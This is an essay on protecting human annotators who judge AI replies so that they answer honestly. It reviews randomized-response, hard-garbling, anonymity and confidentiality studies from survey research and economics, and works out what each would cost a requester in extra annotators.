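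Sayed and colleagues (2026) use a crosswise question whose correct answer is known for every person. They paired the statement "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", which should have been true for everybody, with a second list that repeated either all five numbers or none. Random answerers choose the wrong option half the time, so their share, γ, should be twice the error rate. This estimate is 3 to 20 times as efficient as Atsusaka and Stevenson's, depending on how common random answering is.

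Error rates on the licence question were between about 13% and 20%, which would mean that 25% to 39% of athletes answered at random. But some athletes apparently didn't know they were licensed, because their sports associations had handled the paperwork, so the researchers used a less direct calculation. In the first survey, the doping estimate was 13.0% after they allowed for athletes who always chose "different". It fell to 11.4% when they left out everyone who had got the licence question wrong. They attributed this 1.6-point drop to removing about half of the random answerers, and subtracted another 1.6 points for the other half, which gave 9.8%.

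| Survey | Athletes | Doping estimate, uncorrected | Corrected for always choosing "different" | Also corrected for random answers | Estimated share answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 354 | 16.6% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| B | 325 | 37.4% | 35.7% | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| C | 915 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| D | 813 | 16.1% | 12.9% | 12.4% | 1.3% |

Together, the two corrections reduced the estimates by between 18% and 41%. Athletes who finished quickly also had higher doping estimates in all four surveys, as careless answering would produce. But the corrected estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for survey A runs from 0% to 22%), and nobody knows how many athletes really doped, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the estimates more accurate.

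The correction also depends on people being equally careless on both questions. Athletes might pay less attention to a dull licence question than to one about doping. Sayed and colleagues simulated a case in which the true doping rate was 10%, and 20% of people answered the licence question at random but only 5% did so on the doping question. The correction lowered the estimate to about 2.5%. The indirect calculation assumes that knowing about one's licence is unrelated to doping, which could be wrong if dopers are more likely to have consulted a lawyer.

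The researchers suggest replacing the licence question with one about whether a photo of a street contains a bicycle. Annotators are used to such questions, but those who repeat the procedure often and notice that all five numbers have reappeared may realize that the requester controls the lists, and trust the real questions less.

### How stable the answers are

People don't necessarily answer at random. Meisters and colleagues asked the same mothers the question about smoking twice, about ten days apart. Of the 2,317 who completed both rounds, 778 answered directly and 1,539 used the extended crosswise model with their own month of birth. Neither their smoking during a past pregnancy nor their month of birth could change, so everyone should have given the same answer both times. In the direct group, 94.9% did, compared with 88.6% in the crosswise group.

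People who tick at random repeat their answer half the time by chance, so if random ticking caused all the changes in the crosswise group, about 23% of those mothers must have done it. But about 5% of the mothers who answered directly also changed their answers, so the more complex procedure can't be the only cause of changes. The mothers also answered a crosswise question about whether they were currently on the island of La Réunion, where almost none of them should have been. Their answers suggest that only 3% or 4% were ticking at random.

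These mothers had received a detailed explanation of the procedure, answered test questions about it and got feedback on their mistakes. That may be why they did better than most of the athletes and the Mechanical Turk workers who produced so many false positives. But only 2,317 of the 3,585 women who completed the first round also completed the second, and the more careless women may have dropped out.

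Stable answers are not necessarily honest, either, because a mother who lied the same way twice would count as consistent. The crosswise estimate of smoking was 23.3% in both rounds, compared with 19.5% and 19.8% under direct questioning, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Random answers to preference pairs

Random answering is hard to detect in annotation because many pairs of replies split annotators nearly evenly. If half of annotators truly prefer each reply, each is expected to get 50% of the votes whether nobody answers at random or everybody does. A requester who looked only at that figure could mistake annotators who ignored the replies for annotators with evenly divided opinions.

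Averaging over many pairs can also hide the damage. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the frank reply in half of the pairs and 20% prefer it in the other half. If 20% of annotators answer at random, these shares become 74% and 26%. The average is still 50%, but the preferred reply's lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model learns weaker preferences than people have.

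To detect the problem, the requester needs pairs on which careful annotators would almost all agree, such as one reply that answers the user's question and another that is meaningless text. If careful annotators would all choose the sensible reply, but it gets only 90% of the choices after correcting for the spinner, then about 20% of annotators are answering at random. As with the athletes, that figure applies to the sensitive pairs only if people are equally careful on both.

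### Letting software flip the answers

If software randomly flips the answers, annotators have no randomization instructions to misunderstand or disobey. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* uses the term "hard garbling" for designs like this, in which the survey itself distorts the answers.

The program protects only people who believe that it works as described. Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators prefer the frank reply, but 100 of them suspect that the requester stores their original clicks. If those 100 click the approved reply, the corrected estimate will be 20% on average, the same as if they had lied in answer to a direct question, but with added noise.

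Cheater detection would not find annotators who always click the approved reply out of fear. It detects people who ignore the randomizing device, but here the program does the randomizing, and it flips dishonest clicks in the same way as honest ones. These annotators therefore produce the same data as annotators who really prefer the approved reply.

De Schrijver tried to reassure her participants by having them roll online dice in a separate browser window, where the survey program could not record the result. One participant had trouble copying the link, and another would have preferred real dice. A third thought the survey might have recorded his IP address, which can help identify a computer. Annotators have more reason to suspect that they can be identified, because they usually log in to an account and receive their pay through it.

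Annotators can more easily trust a coin they toss themselves than software that randomizes their answers, but they might not answer as the toss requires. Which method works better depends on whether more annotators distrust the software or ignore the coin toss, and nobody appears to have measured either among people who compare AI replies. An independent organization could run the software and delete the original answers, which would give annotators a reason to trust it even if they don't trust the requester.

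Practice may make the protection more convincing. De Schrijver's survey had only three randomized questions, and some participants remarked that their dice rolls had instructed them to answer honestly every time. That should happen to 42% of people by chance, but it leaves them with little evidence that the dice do anything. An annotator who judges 100 pairs at a keep probability of 0.75 would have about 25 answers reversed. The software could show her each reversal so that she can see the protection working, though she might object to seeing her name next to a reply she had rejected.

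The order of the questions may matter too. In a study of excessive drinking among 1,408 members of a commercial web panel, reported in *Quantifying Under- and Overreporting in Surveys Through a Dual-Questioning-Technique Design* (2015), randomized response was less effective for people who had already given biased answers to direct questions. If annotators behave similarly, adding a spinner after months of direct questions may not make their answers much more honest, especially on pairs they have already judged. New annotators would provide a fairer test, as long as the requester introduces the spinner before asking them any sensitive questions directly.

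## Economic models of deniability and their tests in the laboratory and at work

An annotator given a spinner must decide whether to obey it, and one whose software randomly flips answers must decide whether to click the reply she prefers. In both cases, she weighs the discomfort of lying against what the requester will think of her. Economists' models of this choice help explain when added noise should make people honest and when it should fail.

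### Weighing a lie against a reputation

In 1993, the economist Lars Ljungqvist described survey respondents as people who dislike lying but also dislike being thought to have a stigmatized trait. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) turned this idea into a game between a respondent and an interviewer. The respondent's payoff is h − s × b if she answers honestly and −s × b if she lies. Here h is the value she places on honesty, s is her loss in payoff if the interviewer is certain she has the trait, and b is the probability the interviewer assigns to her having it after seeing her answer.

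For an annotator, the trait is preferring the frank reply. If a share π of annotators prefer it and everybody follows the procedure, Bayes' rule gives the requester's belief after each recorded answer:

b after "frank" = πp / (πp + (1 − π)(1 − p))

b after "approved" = π(1 − p) / (π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p)

Under direct questioning (p = 1), the two beliefs are 100% and 0%. As p falls towards 0.5, both move towards π, so the requester learns less from the answer and the annotator has less to gain from lying.

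Suppose an annotator and 30% of her colleagues prefer the frank reply. She values honesty at 30 cents and would expect to lose $1 of future work if the requester were certain of her preference. With a spinner, she lies if she records "approved" when the honest answer would count as "frank".

| Procedure | Requester's belief after "frank" | Requester's belief after "approved" | What a lie saves her | Better choice |
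|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 100% | 0% | $1.00 | Lie |
| Her own spinner, p = 0.75 | 56% | 12.5% | 44 cents | Lie |
| Her own spinner, p = 0.65 | 44% | 19% | 26 cents | Be honest |
| Software flips her click, p = 0.75 | 56% | 12.5% | 22 cents | Be honest |

Software makes honesty worthwhile at a setting where the spinner does not. With a spinner, an annotator who prefers the frank reply sees where it points before she answers, so she can always get "approved" recorded. With software, clicking "approved" only lowers the chance of a "frank" record from 75% to 25%, so a lie is worth half as much. Annotators who prefer the approved reply also benefit, because they never have to record "frank" themselves.

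The table assumes that other annotators follow the procedure. If they all ignore their spinners and record "approved", a single "frank" stands out, which gives the annotator more reason to lie too. Blume and colleagues found the same problem in their game, where honest answering can be stable, but so can everyone giving the safe answer.

### More honest answers, less information

Blume and colleagues tested the game with 304 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played 40 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, a computer showed one player either a square or a triangle, with equal probability. That player answered a yes-or-no question about the shape, and the other player then estimated the chance that it was a square.

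Having a square was the stigmatized trait. The first player lost 2 units of money for every percentage point in the other player's estimate, up to 200 units. An honest answer earned a bonus of 50 units in half of the sessions and 25 in the rest. Under direct questioning, the computer always asked whether the shape was a triangle. Under randomization, it asked whether the shape was a triangle 60% of the time and whether it was a square 40% of the time, and only the first player saw the question. This is Warner's design with p = 0.6.

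If players cared only about money, nobody with a square would have admitted it under direct questioning. Under randomization, if everyone answered honestly, a "no" would mean a 60% chance of a square and a "yes" a 40% chance. Lying to avoid a "no" would therefore save 40 units, which is less than the larger bonus but more than the smaller one.

The table shows results from the last 20 rounds. The figures in the last row are calculated from the answer rates that Blume and colleagues published, with direct answers taken as true and Warner's formula applied to the randomized ones.

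| | Direct, bonus of 50 | Randomized, bonus of 50 | Direct, bonus of 25 | Randomized, bonus of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers from players with squares | 37% | 89% | 19% | 79% |
| Honest answers from players with triangles | 98% | 90% | 98% | 84% |
| Information per answer, in bits | 0.173 | 0.026 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Estimated share of squares (true share 50%) | 19% | 8% | 10% | −29% |

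Randomization made players with squares far more honest, but it made the answers less informative. The researchers measured mutual information, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the shape on average. It is 1 bit if the answer always reveals the shape and 0 if it reveals nothing. When asked directly, few players admitted to having a square, but those who did were almost always telling the truth, so an admission was very informative. Under randomization, an honest "no" could come from a player with a square or a triangle, depending on the question. Even if everyone had been honest, each randomized answer would have carried only about 0.03 bits, a sixth of what direct questioning achieved with the larger bonus.

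The estimates of the share of squares were inaccurate for another reason. Most of the remaining lies were in the same direction, because players with either shape avoided saying "no", the answer that made a square more likely. With the smaller bonus, players with triangles gave an honest "no" only 63% of the time, a reluctance that resembles the fear of suspicion John and colleagues found among innocent people. At p = 0.6, Warner's formula multiplies any shortfall in "no" answers by five, so a fairly small amount of lying led to an impossible negative estimate.

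Mutual information somewhat overstates how well direct questioning would work with annotators. Players learned the true shape after each round, so they could work out how often people lied and interpret the answers accordingly. A requester never learns how many annotators are hiding a preference, so they can't easily make that adjustment.

The amount of noise also matters. At p = 0.75, fully honest answers would carry about 0.19 bits each, slightly more than direct questioning with the larger bonus and more than twice as much as with the smaller one. But players with their own spinner would save 100 units by lying, twice the larger bonus. If software flipped their answers instead, the expected saving would be 50 units, equal to that bonus. With software, players might therefore have answered honestly and given more information, but the experiment did not test this.

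The players were also more honest than the payments alone would suggest. With the smaller bonus, a "no" raised the other player's average estimate by 20 percentage points under randomization, so it cost 40 units and earned 25. Yet players with squares gave an honest "no" 67% of the time. Blume and colleagues suggest that people already disliked lying when they came to the laboratory. Annotators may dislike it too, in which case some will be honest even when lying would earn them more.

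### When workers can ignore the dice

Randomized response depends on that dislike of lying. In Blume and colleagues' game, if h is zero, the interviewer learns nothing from the answers, however the questions are randomized. In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder study workplaces, where fear of retaliation makes it hard to get the truth. In their theory, randomized response is no better than direct questioning.

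Their argument depends on who controls the record. Suppose a company asks workers about a bullying supervisor and tells each of them to say "yes" if a die lands on 1 or 2. Frightened workers say "no" whatever they roll. The remaining "yes" answers then look more like real complaints, which makes them more dangerous to give, so even more workers say "no". Eventually the only people who say "yes" are those who would have complained openly. Hard garbling avoids this because the survey system, not the worker, changes some answers. Even if every worker says "no", the records will still contain complaints, which makes a real one harder to identify.

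In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, hard garbling did better than direct questioning, as their theory predicted, but randomized response also worked better than the theory allowed. An earlier version of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, from 2019, attributes the departures from theory to imperfectly rational play. In further experiments, behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions when players could learn from other people's experience. A spinner could therefore work in a one-off study of annotators but stop working once they have used it for months and discussed it with each other. Some players also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimated benefit of a method.

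A company that acts on complaints can expose the people who made them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an employee who misbehaves and can threaten to punish anyone who reports him. If the company intervenes only after a complaint, he can infer from the intervention that somebody complained. The company therefore has to make its response less dependent on what the informant said. For annotators, the equivalent signal would be a rejected judgment or an invitation to "retraining" that follows whenever someone picks the frank reply.

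### Harassment at a Bangladeshi garment producer

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested hard garbling in a survey of 2,245 workers at two plants of a large garment producer in Bangladesh. Senior managers wanted to learn how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university institute phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

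The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups that combined different versions of three features:

- **The question method.** Some workers answered directly. For the others, the survey system set two in every ten answers to "yes" whatever the worker said, and left the rest alone.
- **Rapport.** Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, in a short or a longer version.
- **Identifying details.** Some interviewers did not ask for the worker's production team or supervisor.

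The interviewers explained the garbling before asking about harassment. They told workers that the system would record every "yes" correctly but would record some "no" answers as "yes", so at least one in five recorded answers would be "yes".

Garbling makes a recorded complaint weaker evidence that the worker meant to complain. If a share c of workers intend to complain and the system changes a share g of the "no" answers to "yes", the chance that a recorded complaint is real is c / (c + g(1 − c)). The corrected rate for physical harassment in the garbled groups is 5.7%. With c at that rate and g at 20%, the chance is about 23%. Saying "no" also becomes less safe, since one "no" in five is recorded as a complaint. Both effects give a harassed worker less reason to stay silent.

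The main analysis covers 2,143 workers. It excludes 101 interviews by someone who had not followed the procedure for entering answers, and one with a worker under 18. The table shows the share of complaints in the comparison group, who were asked direct questions about their team and had no chat, followed by the change due to each feature. The garbling figures are adjusted for the complaints that the system added.

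| Type of harassment | Comparison group | Hard garbling | Chat to build rapport | No questions about team or supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | +1.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | −0.9 points | +2.8 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

Boudreau and colleagues found that garbling increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%, all statistically significant at the 1% level. The last two increases are so large partly because the starting rates are low, equivalent to six or seven people in a group of roughly 390. Among all workers who answered directly, 1.9% reported physical harassment and 2.8% sexual harassment, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% under garbling. Reports of both roughly tripled, which is still a large effect.

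Garbling increased reports of threats by 12 percentage points among men but only 3 among women. The estimated effect on reports of sexual harassment was also larger among men, though that difference could be due to chance.

Neither treatment meant to build trust had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. The chat may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women and some men found the small talk suspicious. The features may work better together. Combining garbling with a short chat and fewer identifying questions raised reports of threats by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.035), but the estimates for the other two types of harassment were too imprecise to show whether the same was true.

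### Was deniability the reason?

The researchers had no independent record of who had been harassed, so they too had to assume that more reports meant more honesty. Confusion could also have produced extra reports. If about 9% of workers in the garbled groups had answered at random, reported physical harassment would have risen by 4.4 points from that alone. In those groups, 8.8% of workers got at least one of two questions about the procedure wrong. But when the researchers counted all those workers' answers about harassment as "no", garbling still raised reports of each of the three types of harassment by 3.6 to 3.8 points. Confusion therefore probably explains only a small part of the result, unless many workers understood the procedure but answered carelessly.

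Some workers might have lied to damage a supervisor, especially if they wanted his job. Factories usually require about eight years of schooling for promotion to supervisor, so Boudreau and colleagues checked whether garbling had a larger effect on workers who met that standard. The effect wasn't consistently larger for those workers, among either men or women.

Workers might also have responded to the reassuring explanation rather than to the noise. Interviewers promised everyone confidentiality, but they told only the garbled groups that the system made it safe to report a problem. The researchers then asked all the workers directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The garbled and direct groups gave similar answers, which suggests that the explanation had not simply made workers trust the whole survey more. But workers could still have believed that only the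 garbled questions were safe, without caring how the garbling worked.

A follow-up trial should help to settle this. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) plan to survey 5,377 workers in three to five factories, comparing direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%. All groups hear security assurances that are as similar as possible. If the same 5.7% of workers intended to complain, a recorded complaint would be real about 86% of the time at the 1% rate and 23% at the 20% rate. The higher rate therefore offers more protection, and should produce more reports if the amount of protection matters.

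The researchers also planned to test for false positives by asking whether an accident had killed anyone at the factory, because they can compare the answers with newspaper reports. They report having already replicated the main effect in a community survey and a pilot. They planned to finish the main interviews in February 2026, but the registry entry that Boudreau (2026) filed under the same title lists no results.

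### How far the comparison with annotators holds

Annotators, like garment workers, may fear someone who controls their pay, but they have much less to lose from one preference judgment and less to gain from honesty. A harassed worker may hope that a complaint will change her supervisor's behaviour, while an annotator who picks the frank reply gets little except the comfort of having told the truth. The model depends on the ratio of h to s, so low stakes alone don't determine whether an annotator will be honest. An annotator who risks only a few cents will probably be honest without any noise, but one who thinks she could lose her account over a few unpopular choices may need a lot of it.

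The garment workers could also be more confident than annotators that someone else was protecting them. They feared their supervisors, but an outside institute asked the questions, and senior managers wanted to hear the answers. An annotator who uses the requester's own software has no such outsider. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that hard garbling needs a trusted organization to run it, and that randomized response may be better for one-off surveys where people lack that trust.

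Another difference from the models is that the requester may not care what an annotator privately thinks. In the models, the observer penalizes people according to what he infers about them, so noise protects them by weakening the inference. If a requester docks 50 cents for every recorded "frank", noise no longer gives that protection, and an annotator with her own spinner has good reason to ignore its result at any value of p.

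Software would still help in this case, though unfairly. At p = 0.75, clicking "approved" lowers her chance of a penalty from 75% to 25%, which saves her 25 cents on average. If honesty is worth 30 cents to her, she is better off answering honestly. But a quarter of the people who click "approved" would lose 50 cents for a judgment they never made, and they might reasonably quit. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), in which the researchers summarize their Bangladesh study, argues that employers should respond to garbled complaints only with mild measures, such as a training seminar, because some of those affected will be innocent. Rejecting an annotator's work would be too harsh by that standard.

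The factory design also needs changes before it can protect preferences, because it garbles answers in one direction only. Preference pairs need flips both ways, since annotators may disagree about which reply is safe. The factory survey altered exactly two in ten answers instead of deciding each one at random, which removed about 94% of the variance that garbling would otherwise add when 5.7% of workers complain. With two-way flips, fixing the number would remove only about 16% if annotators split 30 to 70, and none if they split evenly.

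The comparison between 1% and 20% garbling would be easier to adapt to preference annotation. A requester could tell one group of annotators that software flips 1 answer in 100, tell another in otherwise identical wording that it flips 25 in 100, and question a third group directly. If, after correction for the flips, the first two groups chose the frank reply equally often and more often than the third, the requester could use the 1% rate and keep almost all of the information in the judgments.

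## Experiments on simpler protections: anonymity, promises and self-administered forms

A requester who wants more honest judgments could try something simpler than adding noise to them, such as leaving annotators' names off the data, promising not to penalize anyone, or hiring another organization to collect the answers. In the survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, leaving out questions about a worker's team and supervisor had no clear effect on reports of harassment. But the interviewers had the workers' phone numbers, so the workers were hardly anonymous. Other experiments have tested stronger protections.

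### What answering alone on a screen already provides

People admit more on a form than to an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, cite a review of seven studies in which people who filled in a questionnaire themselves reported illegal drug use a median of about 1.3 times as often as people who answered an interviewer.

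Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, checked whether such admissions were true. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, asked about good and bad parts of their academic record, and compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates who used the web form admitted more, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated system fell in between.

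The difference between telephone and online answers is sometimes small. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on flattering answers, describes an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections in which overreporting of voting was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% online.

Annotators have no interviewer, so they already have this protection. Gnambs and Kaspar examined whether people also admit more on a computer than on paper. They pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants, on drug use, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse. For each comparison, they divided the share who admitted something on a computer by the share who admitted it on paper. The average ratio was 1.19 (95% CI: 1.11 to 1.28), so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and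 1.17 for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The increases for crime (1.14) and victimization (1.07) could be due to chance.

Gnambs and Kaspar also give a higher figure, 1.51, but that is a regression's prediction for American surveys in 2008 about moderately sensitive behaviour. Their regressions also suggest that computers help much more when people answer alone (1.61) than when others are taking the survey nearby (1.18). An annotator may therefore feel freer to answer honestly at home than in an office where colleagues can see the screen.

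These results might not apply to annotators who log in to an account. Gnambs and Kaspar left out studies that linked sensitive answers to particular people, because earlier research suggested that computers increase disclosure only in anonymous surveys. The paper and computer versions were both anonymous, so anonymity can't explain the gap between them. People may disclose more on a computer because they expect fewer others to see their answers.

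The advantage also seems to depend on the kind of question. Gnambs and Kaspar (2017) later reported in *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* that using computers made almost no difference (an average effect of 0.01) to how people answered questionnaires on personality, mental health and the tendency to give flattering answers. Preference judgments aren't much like personality ratings, but they are closer to those than to admissions of drug use.

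The older meta-analysis of randomized response implies a larger rise over self-completed questionnaires, from 10% to 15%. But this estimate is so imprecise that the true gain could be smaller than the gain from replacing paper with a computer.

### Promises that people may not believe

An anonymous answer has no name attached, while a confidential answer has a name that the collector knows and promises not to reveal. In *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995), Singer and colleagues pooled experiments on such promises. Stronger assurances did not improve survey response in general, but they improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive. Response can mean agreeing to take part, so this result doesn't show that people answered more truthfully.

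Some people don't believe promises of confidentiality. American law protects the confidentiality of census answers, but Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, lists about 20 sets of focus groups and other small studies, from 1978 to 1995, in which participants did not believe or understand this. Some feared that they would lose benefits, and others said they lied about things they didn't want to reveal. These studies are too small to show how common such doubts are. Still, if some people doubt a legal guarantee, they may also doubt a paragraph in a company's annotation guidelines.

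Bursztyn and colleagues compare guarantees of anonymity to what economists call cheap talk, statements that are easy to make and bind nobody. They warn that too much reassurance can backfire by alerting people that a question is sensitive. They consider the evidence on privacy limited. In one experiment they cite, making players anonymous to the experimenter had no significant effect on their behavior in three games about sharing money and trusting others.

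Annotators can find out whether a promise is kept more easily than census respondents can, because many of them work for the same requester repeatedly. An annotator who picks frank replies for months and loses no work has more reason to believe the promise than she did on the first day, though one unexplained rejection could make her doubt it again.

### Taking the name off

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, compared three levels of privacy. They mailed 324 men a questionnaire about sexual assault, childhood abuse, mental health and sexual orientation. The men had served in the US military during the 1990–91 Gulf War and later applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. Like annotators, they had reason to be careful about who was asking, because the letter came from a hospital run by the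 department that handles those benefits.

The first group's questionnaires carried a visible identifying number. In the second group, the number was on the return envelope, and staff separated the questionnaire from the envelope as soon as it arrived. Men in the third group returned an unmarked questionnaire and, separately, a numbered postcard saying that they had done so. Unlike the second method, the third does not rely on the honesty of the staff.

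More privacy did not consistently lead to more disclosure. The share of people who reported sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% across the groups, and was highest in the envelope group, not the fully anonymous one. Each group had only 60 to 70 replies. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that the privacy conditions changed who replied more than how honestly people answered. Researchers who test anonymity on annotators should therefore assign people to conditions only after they have accepted the work, and check whether more people quit in one condition than in another.

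Identifiers don't seem to stop many people from answering a survey. *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* pooled seven experiments on health surveys and found that participation differed by only 2.4 percentage points between identifiable and unidentifiable versions (95% CI: 0.3 to 4.4).

An experiment on academic reviewing comes closer to annotation, because reviewers judge other people's work. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) describes how the organizers of a 2022 AI conference randomly split reviewers and papers between anonymous and named online discussions. The results favoured anonymity overall, though survey answers from 132 reviewers didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Because the experiment tested anonymity among colleagues, it may be relevant to annotators who discuss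 difficult pairs with each other, but it doesn't show what happens when the person who pays them can't see their names.

### Why anonymous answers can be less accurate

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012), in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, found that people tended to report more undesirable behaviour when they were completely anonymous, but their reports became less accurate. This casts doubt on whether more admissions mean more honesty. The researchers' explanation is that anonymity gives people less reason to make themselves look good, but also makes them feel less accountable, so they have less reason to take care.

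The second effect could be stronger among annotators than among survey volunteers, because annotators paid by the task earn more per hour if they rush. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 annotators prefer the frank reply and 100 of those 300 hide it. Direct questioning records 900 judgments correctly. If anonymity made those 100 honest but led 200 annotators to click at random, about 100 of the random clicks would be wrong, so about 900 judgments would still be correct. On a pair where nobody had anything to hide, the same carelessness would make about 100 judgments wrong, with no gain in honesty to offset them.

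It would therefore make sense to collect only the contested pairs anonymously and keep names on the rest, where the requester can check accuracy. But annotators could then tell which pairs the requester considers sensitive. Mixing ordinary pairs into the anonymous batches would make this less obvious.

Software can also discourage rushing without recording who rushed. Eckman and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which messages asking fast respondents to slow down worked and did not make them quit. The annotation program could show such messages during a session and keep no record of them.

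Anonymity won't help if one answer takes longer than the other. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who learn that a "yes" leads to more questions and start saying "no" to finish sooner. If annotators had to write an explanation only when they picked the frank reply, they might pick the approved reply to save time, even if they were anonymous. The requester could fix this by asking for an explanation after both choices or after neither.

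### Four protections for annotators

Removing worker identifiers means more than deleting names. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2013 study showing that the apparently anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk could reveal personal information. They also cite an older finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together can single out 87% of Americans. A requester would also have to delete exact times and any code linking one person's judgments, because someone could match these with login records.

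The requester still has to pay annotators, and could do so by adapting the separate postcard that Murdoch and colleagues used. Everyone who finishes a batch could receive the same payment code and enter it on a separate page. A shared code wouldn't identify anyone, but annotators could pass it to friends who had done no work. Similarly, Murdoch and colleagues couldn't tell whether someone had returned a postcard without a questionnaire.

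They also printed a short code on each questionnaire that described the man broadly, for example as an Army veteran aged 50 or over who received disability benefits. Preference judgments could likewise carry a label such as "native Spanish speaker, passed the quiz", which might fit hundreds of annotators. The requester could then compare groups without following individuals. This would not affect a standard reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the number of people who picked each reply.

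This works only if the requester deletes the links. If the requester secretly keeps its login records, or a hacker copies them before they are deleted, every real judgment can be traced to a person. If annotators had randomized their answers before submitting them, the same leak would reveal only the randomized answers.

An outside organization could run the task and pass on only the totals for each pair, so that the requester never receives the annotators' names. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a study that did something similar with online petitions, in which researchers saw how many people in each group had signed but not who they were. If only one annotator judges a pair, the total is that person's judgment, so the organization must also keep secret who judged which pair. Its records could still leak, and the requester, as its paying customer, might press it to hand them over. Randomizing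 the answers before they reach the organization would protect annotators against both risks.

A written promise is the cheapest of the four. It could state that annotators will receive the same pay and the same access to future work whichever reply they prefer. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents tend not to read instructions, so few annotators may see a promise on page 12 of the guidelines. Mayer describes interviews that led one researcher to recommend privacy explanations for specific questions instead of one for the whole questionnaire. A requester could likewise put one sentence beside each batch of contested pairs, short enough not to alarm annotators. But the company could break its promise by rejecting an annotator's work for "low quality", and she could not prove the real reason.

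The requester could make that harder by automatically accepting every judgment on contested pairs without reviewing it. These judgments would also have to be excluded from automatic scoring, because software that ranks annotators by how often they agree with the majority would penalize dissent even if no human looked. The records would still exist, however, so a new manager could read them later, or a hacker could publish them.

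Randomization would therefore mainly add protection against a broken promise or a data leak, which these measures don't cover. It would protect someone who judges hundreds of similar pairs only partially. Noise also doesn't stop a company from docking pay for every recorded "frank", so a requester who randomizes judgments still needs to make the promise about pay. In practice, the requester is choosing whether to add randomization to that promise.

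Randomizing answers is worth the extra noise only if many annotators would doubt the promise alone. But people who don't trust a company's promise probably won't trust its software to randomly flip their answers either, so the company might have to let them toss their own coins and accept the mistakes they make.

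## The statistical price, and what happens to checks on annotators

Adding randomization to a promise of equal pay reduces the information in each judgment, so the requester has to buy more judgments to reach the same precision. It also makes it harder to tell careful annotators from careless ones.

### How many more annotators it takes

Warner's estimator, π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1), starts from λ, the share of annotators recorded as choosing the frank reply. If n annotators each judge a pair once, sampling gives that share a variance of λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing the share by 2p − 1 divides its variance by the square of that number:

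variance = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

Since λ = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p), multiplying out gives λ(1 − λ) = (2p − 1)²π(1 − π) + p(1 − p). The variance therefore has two parts:

variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues explain that the first part is the ordinary variance of a direct question, and the second is the variance that randomization adds. The second part does not depend on what annotators think. It is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.5.

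Suppose 30% of annotators truly prefer the frank reply, and a requester asks 1,000 annotators. Under direct questioning, if everyone is honest, the variance of the estimate is 0.00021 and the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. At p = 0.75, randomization adds 0.00075 to the variance, which raises the standard error to 3.1 points. The requester would need about 4,600 annotators, 4.6 times as many, to get back to 1.4 points.

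The factor depends on both the keep probability and how divided annotators are:

| Keep probability | ε | 50–50 split | 30–70 split | 10–90 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 4 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 11 | 13 | 29 |

Randomization increases the number of annotators needed by a larger factor when annotators nearly agree, because a direct question would have measured their opinion very precisely. The factor also rises steeply as p falls, which is another reason to let software flip the answers. In the economic model, the annotator who valued honesty at 30 cents needed a setting such as p = 0.65 with her own spinner, which takes 13 times as many annotators as a direct question. With software, p = 0.75 was enough, which takes 4.6 times as many.

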